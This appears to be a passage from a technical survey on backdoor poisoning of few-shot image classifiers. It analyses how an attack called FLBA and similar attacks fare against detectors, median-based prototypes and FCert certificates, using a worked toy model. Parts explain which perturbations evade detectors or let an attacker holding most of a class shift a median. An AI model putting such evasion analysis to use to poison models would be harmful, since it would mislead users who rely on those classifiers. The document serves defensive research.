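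$$(z_i+v)-(\bar z+v)=z_i-\bar z.$$

If poisoning moves every support embedding in a class by the same vector, the distances within the class stay the same. If the embeddings instead move a share $s$ of the way towards a single trigger point, those distances are multiplied by $1-s$, and the poisoned class looks more consistent than a clean one. Both cases are relevant to FLBA because it alters every support photograph.

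Even in a large dataset, detectors can miss most of the poisoned examples. *RPP* (2026) compares detectors on poisoned training sets. Spectral signatures caught 93.1% of the poisoned images from BadNets but only 12.1% of those from Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Activation clustering, which splits each class into groups of similar embeddings, caught 97.8% for BadNets and 9.3% for Narcissus. On Narcissus it also flagged 26.7% of the clean images, so it was more likely to flag a clean image than a poisoned one. Another detector, ASSET, caught 92.1% of the poisoned Narcissus images.

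### Testing a support set against itself

Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering*, describe a detector designed for few-shot classifiers. It checks the support photographs of one class at a time:

1. Set one photograph aside as a practice query and keep the others as a smaller support set.
2. Classify the practice query and record its score for each class.
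3. Pass the smaller support set, but not the practice query, through a filter that removes fine detail.
4. Classify the practice query again and add up the changes in its scores.
5. Flag the class if the total exceeds a threshold.

If $A$ is the smaller support set, $x$ the practice query, $r$ the filter and $h$ the classifier's scores, the total is

$$U=\lVert h(r(A),x)-h(A,x)\rVert_1.$$

The filter should have little effect on clean photographs but disrupt a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. The user can set the threshold by measuring $U$ on clean support sets and choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms. With a rate of 5% per class, a clean 5-way task would cause at least one false alarm about 23% of the time.

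The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A standard autoencoder worked poorly, so Tan and colleagues trained theirs to preserve the image's embedding as well as its pixels. This training required no poisoned images and no photographs of the test classes.

The detector was tested on relation networks and cross-attention networks, which compare image regions before measuring similarity. The attacker altered all five photographs of one class so that the classifier would mislabel genuine queries of that class. One attack, PGD, changed no pixel by more than 12 brightness levels. The other, CW-SGD, had no fixed pixel limit but penalised large overall changes.

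Tan and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned set gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With the autoencoder, the AUROC was between 0.974 and 0.999 on miniImageNet and bird photographs.

The 2021 paper by Tan and colleagues uses the same detector and adds ProtoNets, more filters and weaker attacks. The table gives the AUROC for ProtoNets under the strongest version of each attack.

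| Filter | PGD, miniImageNet | PGD, birds | CW-SGD, miniImageNet | CW-SGD, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.942 |
| Median of neighbouring pixels | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.945 | 0.929 |
| Smooth reconstruction of random pixels | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.928 |
| Random noise | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.902 | 0.885 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 0.357 | 0.057 | 0.422 | 0.261 |

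A value below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked clean sets as more suspicious than poisoned ones. The median filter is much simpler than the autoencoder and worked almost as well here. Two general-purpose outlier detectors, ODIN and isolation forest, did well in some settings but failed in others.

Checking whether the support photographs classify one another correctly is a misleading substitute for the filter, because poisoned photographs did better on this check than clean ones. On miniImageNet, the ProtoNet classified 67.9% of the practice queries correctly with clean photographs and 99.9% with photographs poisoned by PGD. Perfect agreement is not a reliable warning either, because clean photographs can also produce it. If each of five clean photographs had a 67.9% chance of a correct label, all five would be right about 14% of the time. At the 84.3% measured for clean bird photographs,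 this rises to 43%.

Tan and colleagues also tested the cross-attention network with only one of the five photographs poisoned. Detection became less reliable, partly because the poisoned photograph may be the one set aside, which the filter does not affect. They suggest averaging the score over several splits. Poisoning only one photograph weakened the attack even more than it weakened detection.

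### Would this detector catch a backdoor?

None of these attacks was a backdoor, because they had no trigger and no target class. Like them, FLBA uses faint perturbations, and its limit of 8 brightness levels lies between the 6 and 12 that Tan and colleagues tested with PGD. But FLBA may be harder to detect because it can succeed with a much smaller shift.

For a ProtoNet, suppose the filter moves the prototype of the smaller support set from $c$ to $c+\Delta$. The practice query's score for that class, which is minus the squared distance, changes by

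$$2\Delta^\top(f(x)-c)-\lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

In the toy model, all photographs of a class have the same embedding, so the first term is zero and the detector's score is $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. An attacker who alters only the kingfisher class must move its prototype by more than $\sqrt2\,a$, the distance between two class means, to make the classifier mislabel genuine kingfishers. If the filter completely undoes the perturbation, the score is more than $2a^2$.

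FLBA doesn't need to move the prototypes as far as the other attack does. With attraction and repulsion both at 0.2, the weakest successful trigger has a b/a of 1.58, so each prototype moves by $0.32a$. The detector's score would be about $0.1a^2$, a twentieth of the other attack's minimum. Whether that score would stand out depends on how much the filter changes clean photographs, which the toy model leaves out. Running the published detector on FLBA's support sets would show whether it does.

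The detector may also miss a visible patch, because the median filter uses a 2 × 2 pixel window and would leave most of a 16 × 16 patch intact. The ecologist could still see such a patch. An attacker who knows about the filter could include it in the gradient calculation and search for perturbations that survive it. Tan and colleagues did not design their attacks to evade the detector.

### How FLBA fared against standard checks

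Liu and colleagues tested FLBA against three common defences. They used Baseline++ for the fine-tuning test and probably for the other two, so the results do not measure how well these defences protect a ProtoNet.

One defence changed the images' brightness, contrast, saturation or hue. The largest changes in saturation had the most effect, but they reduced the ASR only from 92.7% to 91.6%, and BA fell by the same amount. A ProtoNet user could easily make such changes before embedding the photographs, but they would probably help little, because a moderate colour adjustment leaves much of the fine pixel pattern in place. Tan and colleagues' filters are more promising, although Liu and colleagues did not test any filters of that kind. The ecologist could apply one to all 25 photographs before computing the prototypes.

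Neural Cleanse compares the sizes of the patterns it reconstructs for each class, and an anomaly index above 2 suggests a backdoor. The index was 0.67 for FLBA and 1.04 for WaNet, so neither was detected. It was 2.25 for Refool and 3.04 for Blended. BadNets was well above the threshold, though the paper gives its index as 4.64 in the table and 4.06 in the text.

This check could work on a ProtoNet because it needs only class scores and gradients, not a trained last layer. But with five classes it has only five pattern sizes to compare, again very few for an outlier test. Even a correct warning would identify only the target class, not the poisoned photographs. The ecologist could replace that class's photographs, but FLBA also alters photographs of the other classes, and altering those alone gave an ASR of 73.8% on Baseline++.

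The remaining defence was to fine-tune the classifier on clean images. When these images came from another dataset, the ASR fell sharply in the first epoch, then levelled off at the 77.5% mentioned earlier. A plain ProtoNet has no trained last layer to fine-tune, so the ecologist would have to recompute the prototypes from clean photographs, if any were available.

### Adapting the encoder to the task

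*Adapting Few-Shot Classification via In-Process Defense* deals with a backdoor in a pre-trained model instead of poisoned support photographs. Its method estimates the user's kind of task from the support set and summarises it in a task representation. This representation guides how the network extracts features from each image, so that the trigger no longer matches. A random component helps the method represent the range of possible tasks.

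According to the paper's abstract, the method withstood backdoor attacks on Meta-Dataset and also improved adaptation to few-shot tasks. The abstract includes no attack success rates, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The defence would be most relevant to a backdoored encoder like the one in *BadEncoder*, although a ProtoNet with this adaptation would no longer have a fixed encoder.

Adapting the encoder to each task does not identify poisoned support photographs. Because the task representation depends on the support set, poisoned photographs could influence how the network embeds every query, as they can in Simple CNAPs. But the adaptation might also weaken FLBA's perturbations, since the attacker computed them for the encoder before it was adapted. No published test appears to show which effect would be larger.

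### Newer detectors

Recent work on unreliable support sets mostly concerns accidental errors. In *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) calculate weights that reduce the influence of irrelevant or misleading support images and image regions. This might weaken the effect of a visible trigger patch, but they did not design the method for backdoor triggers.

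Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-guided Diffusion for Noise Few-Shot Learning*, first estimate a low-dimensional subspace that contains most of a class's variation. If the columns of $U_k$ span this subspace, a photograph with embedding $f_i$ has the residual

$$e_i=\lVert f_i-U_kU_k^\top f_i\rVert^2.$$

The method also compares each photograph's embedding with a vector that represents the class's meaning. It flags a photograph only if the residual is large and the embedding matches that vector poorly. It then repairs the flagged embedding instead of discarding it.

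With a CLIP encoder on miniImageNet, accuracy was 90.6% with correct labels, 80.0% when 40% of the labels were swapped and 63.8% when 60% were. Wu and colleagues also report tests with outliers, but not with triggers. FLBA's photographs have correct labels and may still match the class's meaning well, so the method might not flag them.

The residual can also mislead when one photograph is extreme. In the toy model, suppose one of five kingfisher photographs has a trigger of strength $b=3a$, and we fit a one-dimensional subspace. The triggered photograph's embedding is so far from the origin that it largely determines the subspace. Its residual is only $0.28a^2$, while each clean photograph has a residual of $0.78a^2$, so the clean ones look more suspicious. Scaling every embedding to length 1 before finding the subspace reverses this: the triggered photograph's residual becomes 0.84, and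 each clean one's about 0.01.

Two recent defences have "prototype" in their names but protect classifiers that train on much more data than a few-shot support set. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025) describes fine-tuning a backdoored classifier on a small amount of clean data. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), Guo, Pintor and colleagues use a tiny set of trusted examples to guide training on a poisoned dataset.

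Trusted examples could also help the ecologist detect a shift shared by a whole class, but a few may not be enough. Suppose kingfisher embeddings typically lie half as far from their own mean as two class means lie from each other. The distance between one trusted photograph and a clean five-photograph prototype would then typically be 0.55 times the distance between class means. The smallest successful FLBA-style shift in the earlier example would raise this only to about 0.59. With ten trusted photographs, the distance between their mean and the prototype would grow from 0.27 to 0.35, which is easier to notice, but the ecologist could use those photographs as the support set instead.

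## Does replacing the class mean stop the attack?

A user can replace the class mean with a summary that a few altered photographs cannot move far, such as a median. In theory this stops or weakens a backdoor that relies on one or two poisoned photographs out of five. It does not stop FLBA, which alters every photograph. The best-developed defence of this kind, FCert, calculates how many altered photographs each prediction is certain to withstand. That number varies by query and is always less than half of the photographs in a class. Nobody appears to have tested FCert against a backdoor.

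### Medians and trimmed means

Three alternatives to the mean are common:

- The *coordinate median* takes the median of each number in the embedding separately.
- The *trimmed mean* drops the largest and smallest values of each number and averages the rest.
- The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to the support embeddings. Liang and colleagues compute it by repeatedly averaging the embeddings, each time giving less weight to those further from the current estimate.

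The table compares them for five photographs per class. The last column gives the number of clean photographs whose mean would be equally accurate if embeddings follow a normal distribution.

| Class summary | Altered photographs that cannot move it arbitrarily far | Equivalent number of photographs for a mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean (one value dropped at each end) | 1 | 4.4 |
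| Coordinate median | 2 | 3.5 |
| Geometric median | 2 | close to 5 when embeddings have many dimensions |

In the toy model, all clean photographs of a class have the same embedding, so one triggered kingfisher photograph in five has no effect on any of the three alternatives. Real photographs vary, so a triggered photograph can have some effect. Suppose each clean kingfisher embedding's distance from its class mean is half the distance between two class means, and that these deviations are at right angles to one another and to the trigger. One triggered photograph can then move the geometric median by at most 0.22 times a clean photograph's distance from the class mean, however strong the trigger is. The attack is harder but still works if b/a exceeds about 6.5, compared with 2.36 for the mean. With two triggered photographs, the threshold is about 2.4, compared with 1.77 for the mean.

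Liang and colleagues measured the geometric median's accuracy with mislabelled photographs instead of triggers. They used 5-way 5-shot tasks on miniImageNet and the same four-layer encoder for each method in the table. "Learned weighting", their own method, trains a transformer to give less weight to photographs that look mislabelled.

| Share of wrong labels | Mean | Geometric median | Learned weighting | Mean after removing the mislabelled photographs |
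|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.2% |
| 20% | 62.4% | 63.2% | 65.1% | 66.1% |
| 40% | 51.4% | 51.9% | 56.7% | 62.6% |
| 60% | 38.3% | 39.3% | 42.6% | 56.9% |

The geometric median did not reduce accuracy on clean photographs, but it recovered little of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. One likely reason is that a mislabelled photograph is often not much further from the class than a correctly labelled one. A median helps most against distant outliers, such as a strong visible trigger would produce, so these results may understate how well it works against that kind of trigger.

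Researchers still replace the mean to limit the effect of accidental errors. *F2LP-AP* (2026) describes a graph node classifier that builds its prototypes from geometric medians because outliers and wrong labels shift the mean.

### How FCert classifies a photograph

FCert, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, builds no prototype. To classify a query, it takes these steps:

1. Measure the distance from the query to every support photograph of a class.
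2. Drop the K′ largest and the K′ smallest distances.
3. Average the rest to get the class's *robust distance*.
4. Repeat for every class and choose the one with the smallest robust distance.

If the sorted distances for a class are $d_1\le d_2\le\dots\le d_K$, its robust distance is

$$R=\frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i.$$

Wang and colleagues normally use squared Euclidean distance and the largest K′ that leaves at least one distance to average. With five photographs per class, K′ is 2, so only the median distance remains.

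Averaging distances already differs from averaging embeddings, even before FCert drops any. If $c$ is the class mean and $z$ the query's embedding, then

$$\frac1K\sum_i\lVert z-f(x_i)\rVert^2=\lVert z-c\rVert^2+\frac1K\sum_i\lVert f(x_i)-c\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the scatter of the class, so a class with one distant photograph is penalized. In the toy model with one triggered photograph in five, this penalty alone raises the minimum b/a from 2.36 to 3.16. Clean kingfisher photographs are also misclassified above 3.16, so the attack can no longer succeed without reducing accuracy.

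Comparing classes by median distance, which limits the effect of extreme distances, protects the classifier further. A triggered woodpecker photograph has a squared distance of $b^2$ to every clean woodpecker photograph, $2a^2+b^2$ to a clean kingfisher photograph and $2a^2$ to a triggered one. If one or two of the five kingfisher photographs carry the trigger, the median for the kingfisher class is still $2a^2+b^2$, which is always larger than $b^2$, so the attack fails. With three triggered photographs, the median falls to $2a^2$, and the attack works if $b/a$ exceeds 1.41.

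| Triggered kingfisher photographs (of 5) | ProtoNet: attack works above b/a of | ProtoNet: clean kingfishers keep their label below b/a of | FCert: attack works above b/a of | FCert: clean kingfishers keep their label below b/a of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.36 | 7.07 | never works | no limit |
| 2 | 1.77 | 3.54 | never works | no limit |
| 3 | 1.54 | 2.36 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Even with three triggered photographs, an attack on FCert makes the classifier mislabel clean kingfishers, which the ecologist might notice.

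### The certificate

Wang and colleagues prove how far an attacker can change a robust distance. To make the correct class look as far away as possible, the best strategy is to replace its T closest photographs with distant ones. Every remaining distance then moves T places down the sorted list, and the average covers larger values. If T is at most K′, the robust distance can rise no higher than

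$$\overline R(T)=\frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} d_i.$$

To make a wrong class look close, the attacker instead replaces its T furthest photographs with very close ones. The robust distance can then fall no lower than

$$\underline R(T)=\frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1-T}^{K-K'-T} d_i.$$

If the upper bound for the predicted class is smaller than the lower bound for every other class, no attack of size T can change the prediction. The largest T for which this holds is the query's *certified poisoning size*.

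For example, suppose a woodpecker query has distances of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 to the woodpecker photographs and 7, 8, 10, 11 and 13 to the kingfisher photographs, and the other species are further away. FCert compares the medians, 4 and 10, and predicts "woodpecker". An attacker who alters one photograph in every class can raise the first median only to 6 and lower the second only to 8, so the prediction stays the same. Altering two in every class can produce medians of 9 and 7, so the prediction could change. The certified size is therefore one photograph per class.

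If the attacker can alter only a fixed total across all classes, the certified size in this example is two. The attacker could raise the woodpecker median to 9, lower the kingfisher median to 7, or move them to 6 and 8 respectively, but none of these is enough. Wang and colleagues call an attack with a separate allowance for each class an *individual attack* and one with a shared total a *group attack*.

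The certified size must stay below half of a class. If the attacker controls three of five photographs, the median distance can come from one of them and be as large or small as the encoder allows. FCert can tolerate at most two of the attacker's photographs in a class of five, four in a class of ten or seven in a class of 15. Wang and colleagues also prove that their certified sizes cannot be increased without further assumptions, because some attack with one more photograph would change the prediction or cause a tie.

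The ecologist has only the support set that arrived, which may already be poisoned. The same bounds still apply, because the clean set differs from the poisoned one only by the photographs the attacker altered. If FCert certifies a query against two alterations and the attacker made no more than two, the clean set would have given the same label.

### FCert's results

Wang and colleagues tested FCert on birds (CUB200-2011), small everyday photographs (CIFAR-FS) and tieredImageNet, with CLIP and DINOv2 as encoders. Their tasks had 5 classes with 5 photographs each, 10 with 10, or 15 with 15. They compared it with five other methods:

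- ProtoNet
- linear probing, which trains a linear layer on the support embeddings
- k-nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the support photographs closest to the query
- bagging, which trains 1,000 ProtoNets on small random samples of the support set and lets them vote
- deep partition aggregation (DPA), which splits the support set into separate groups, builds a ProtoNet from each and lets them vote

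Voting limits the damage. In DPA, for example, one altered photograph can affect only one group's vote. But each ProtoNet in these tests had about one photograph per class, which makes it less accurate than a ProtoNet built from the whole set.

Wang and colleagues measured *certified accuracy*, the share of queries that the classifier labels correctly and that have at least the required certified size. Accuracy can't fall below this share under any attack of that size. ProtoNet and linear probing offer no such guarantee, so the researchers measured the accuracy of these two methods under the feature-collision attack described earlier. FCert's certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy of either method under that attack. It was also higher than the certified accuracy of the three voting methods, for both encoders and all three datasets. Without an attack, FCert was about as accurate as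 ProtoNet and linear probing.

The extra protection added almost no time. On the bird photographs with CLIP, FCert took 0.36 milliseconds to classify a query, compared with 0.34 for ProtoNet and 13.92 for bagging.

Lai and colleagues later repeated part of the comparison with CLIP in 5-way 10-shot tasks. The table gives certified accuracy by the total number of altered photographs. LeFCert, their extension of FCert, also uses the name of each class.

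| Dataset | Method | 0 altered | 1 altered | 3 altered | 5 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | k-nearest neighbours | 80% | 76% | 48% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | DPA | 88% | 86% | 60% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| tieredImageNet | k-nearest neighbours | 82% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| tieredImageNet | DPA | 88% | 82% | 66% | 0% |
| tieredImageNet | FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
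| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% |
| Birds | k-nearest neighbours | 86% | 78% | 46% | 0% |
| Birds | DPA | 94% | 92% | 66% | 0% |
| Birds | FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% | 0% |
| Birds | LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% | 0% |

FCert's lead over DPA is less clear here than in the original tests. DPA did slightly better on two datasets when one photograph was altered, and the two methods tied on birds when three were altered. But each figure comes from only 50 queries, so a difference of two percentage points is one query photograph.

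Every method's guaranteed accuracy drops to zero at five altered photographs because the attacker could put all five in one class of ten. An actual attack might do less damage. Wang and colleagues ran one on FCert, using 15 bird photographs per class and K′ set to 5. Accuracy was 98.0% with no altered photographs, 94.0% with four in every class and 53.6% with six, which is beyond the guarantee. With eight, more than half of each class, it was zero.

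### When the attacker alters most of a class

Medians and trimmed means rely on a clean majority, and FLBA doesn't leave one. If the attacker moves every embedding in a class by the same vector, the mean, both medians and the trimmed mean also move by that vector.

FCert does no better than a ProtoNet in the toy model. Each class is still a single point after FLBA moves it, so both classifiers compare the same distances. With attraction and repulsion both at 0.2, the attack works against either once b/a exceeds 1.58.

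A median can even help an attacker who controls a bare majority of the photographs. Suppose faint perturbations move three of the five kingfisher embeddings a fifth of the way towards their triggered versions. A ProtoNet's mean includes the two clean photographs, so the attack needs a b/a of at least 2.98. FCert's median comes from the altered photographs alone, which lowers the minimum to 2.36, the same as if the attacker had altered all five. In both cases, clean kingfishers keep their label unless the trigger is much stronger.

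Lai and colleagues can certify some predictions past the halfway point by assuming that each alteration is tiny. They replace the encoder with a smoothed version, which averages the embeddings of 1,000 noisy copies of each photograph. If $r$ is the Euclidean size of the change to a photograph and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise, the smoothed embedding can move by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\;r.$$

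With $\sigma$ set to 1 and $r$ to 0.1, an embedding can move by no more than 0.08. When a diffusion model removed the noise before encoding, certified accuracy on tieredImageNet was 62% with five altered photographs and 28% with nine. On CIFAR-FS, the figures were 24% and 2%. The method takes about an hour for ten tieredImageNet tasks, compared with five seconds for LeFCert.

This guarantee would not cover FLBA. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 8 brightness levels across an 84 × 84 colour photograph can have a size of 4.6, about 46 times the limit in the tests. The formula would then allow an embedding to move by up to 3.6, but two embeddings of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so this bound would not restrict the movement at all.

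Information that the attacker cannot alter may be more useful. LeFCert adds the query's distance to the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a kingfisher". Wu and colleagues build a prototype that combines a weighted average of the photographs with a centre based on the meaning of the class. If the weights of the photographs add up to $W$ and the centre has weight $\gamma$, a shift shared by all the photographs moves the prototype only

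$$\frac{W}{W+\gamma}$$

as far. Giving the centre as much weight as the photographs would halve the shift, although the trigger might still be strong enough. LeFCert's text has a similar role, but its influence partly depends on the support photographs, and neither method appears to have faced FLBA.

### What the certificate does not promise

FCert's certificate guarantees the label that the clean support set would give, even if that label is wrong. As explained earlier, a trigger that moves images far enough towards the kingfisher class works without poison. In the toy model, if the trigger moves a woodpecker by $2a$ in that direction, FCert labels the woodpecker a kingfisher and certifies that label against two alterations per class.

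If the encoder has been backdoored with *BadEncoder*, clean support photographs already produce the attacker's label, so FCert's certificate protects that label. Wang and colleagues assume that a trusted party supplies the encoder and leave compromised encoders to future work. They also note that a backdoor attacker changes both the support set and the query, while FCert addresses only changes to the support set, so they suggest combining it with a certified defence against adversarial examples.

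Changes to the query can weaken other guarantees too. In a test described in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), very small changes to the test images reduced a retinal scan classifier's certified accuracy on backdoored inputs to below 50%, even without poisoned training data. The method could not rule out a successful attack on the remaining inputs, though an attack would not necessarily succeed on them.

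A strong trigger may also make FCert's certificate harder to obtain. Suppose two clean woodpecker photographs differ by $0.4a$ in the trigger's direction. Their squared distances from a triggered query with $b=3a$ then differ by about $2.4a^2$, which is more than the $2a^2$ that separates the species. Replacing one or two photographs can therefore change the median enough to break the certificate. The published certified accuracies are for ordinary queries, so they do not measure how often FCert could certify a triggered one.

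In another respect, the certificate is stricter than it needs to be for backdoors. It lets the attacker choose new poison for each query, whereas a backdoor attacker must use the same support set for all of them. Lai and colleagues calculated a *collective* certificate that accounts for this shared support set. With four altered photographs, it raised LeFCert's certified accuracy from 90% to 94% on CIFAR-FS and from 71% to 85% on tieredImageNet.

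For a backdoor, the most useful guarantee would be that a triggered query does not receive the target label. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, proving an output cannot change is not enough for security, and it proposes certificates against specific harmful changes. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) covers guarantees against backdoors in general, but does not specifically address class prototypes.

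### Attacks designed to get past a median

No published attack appears to target FCert or LeFCert. The closest evidence comes from federated learning, where a server combines updates to a shared model instead of photographs. One defence, *median of means*, averages the updates in groups and takes the median of the group averages. This provably limits the influence of any single update, but *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that an attacker who adapts to the defence can still push the median in the desired direction. *BackFed* (2025), a comparison of many attacks and defences, finds that medians and trimmed means do not effectively stop attackers who send malicious updates over many rounds.

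In such attacks, small shifts can build up over successive rounds. An ecologist computes each class summary only once, so an attacker who alters a minority of the photographs gets only one small shift. Prototype-based federated learning has repeated rounds, so a median of the parties' prototypes might protect it less than a median would protect the ecologist.
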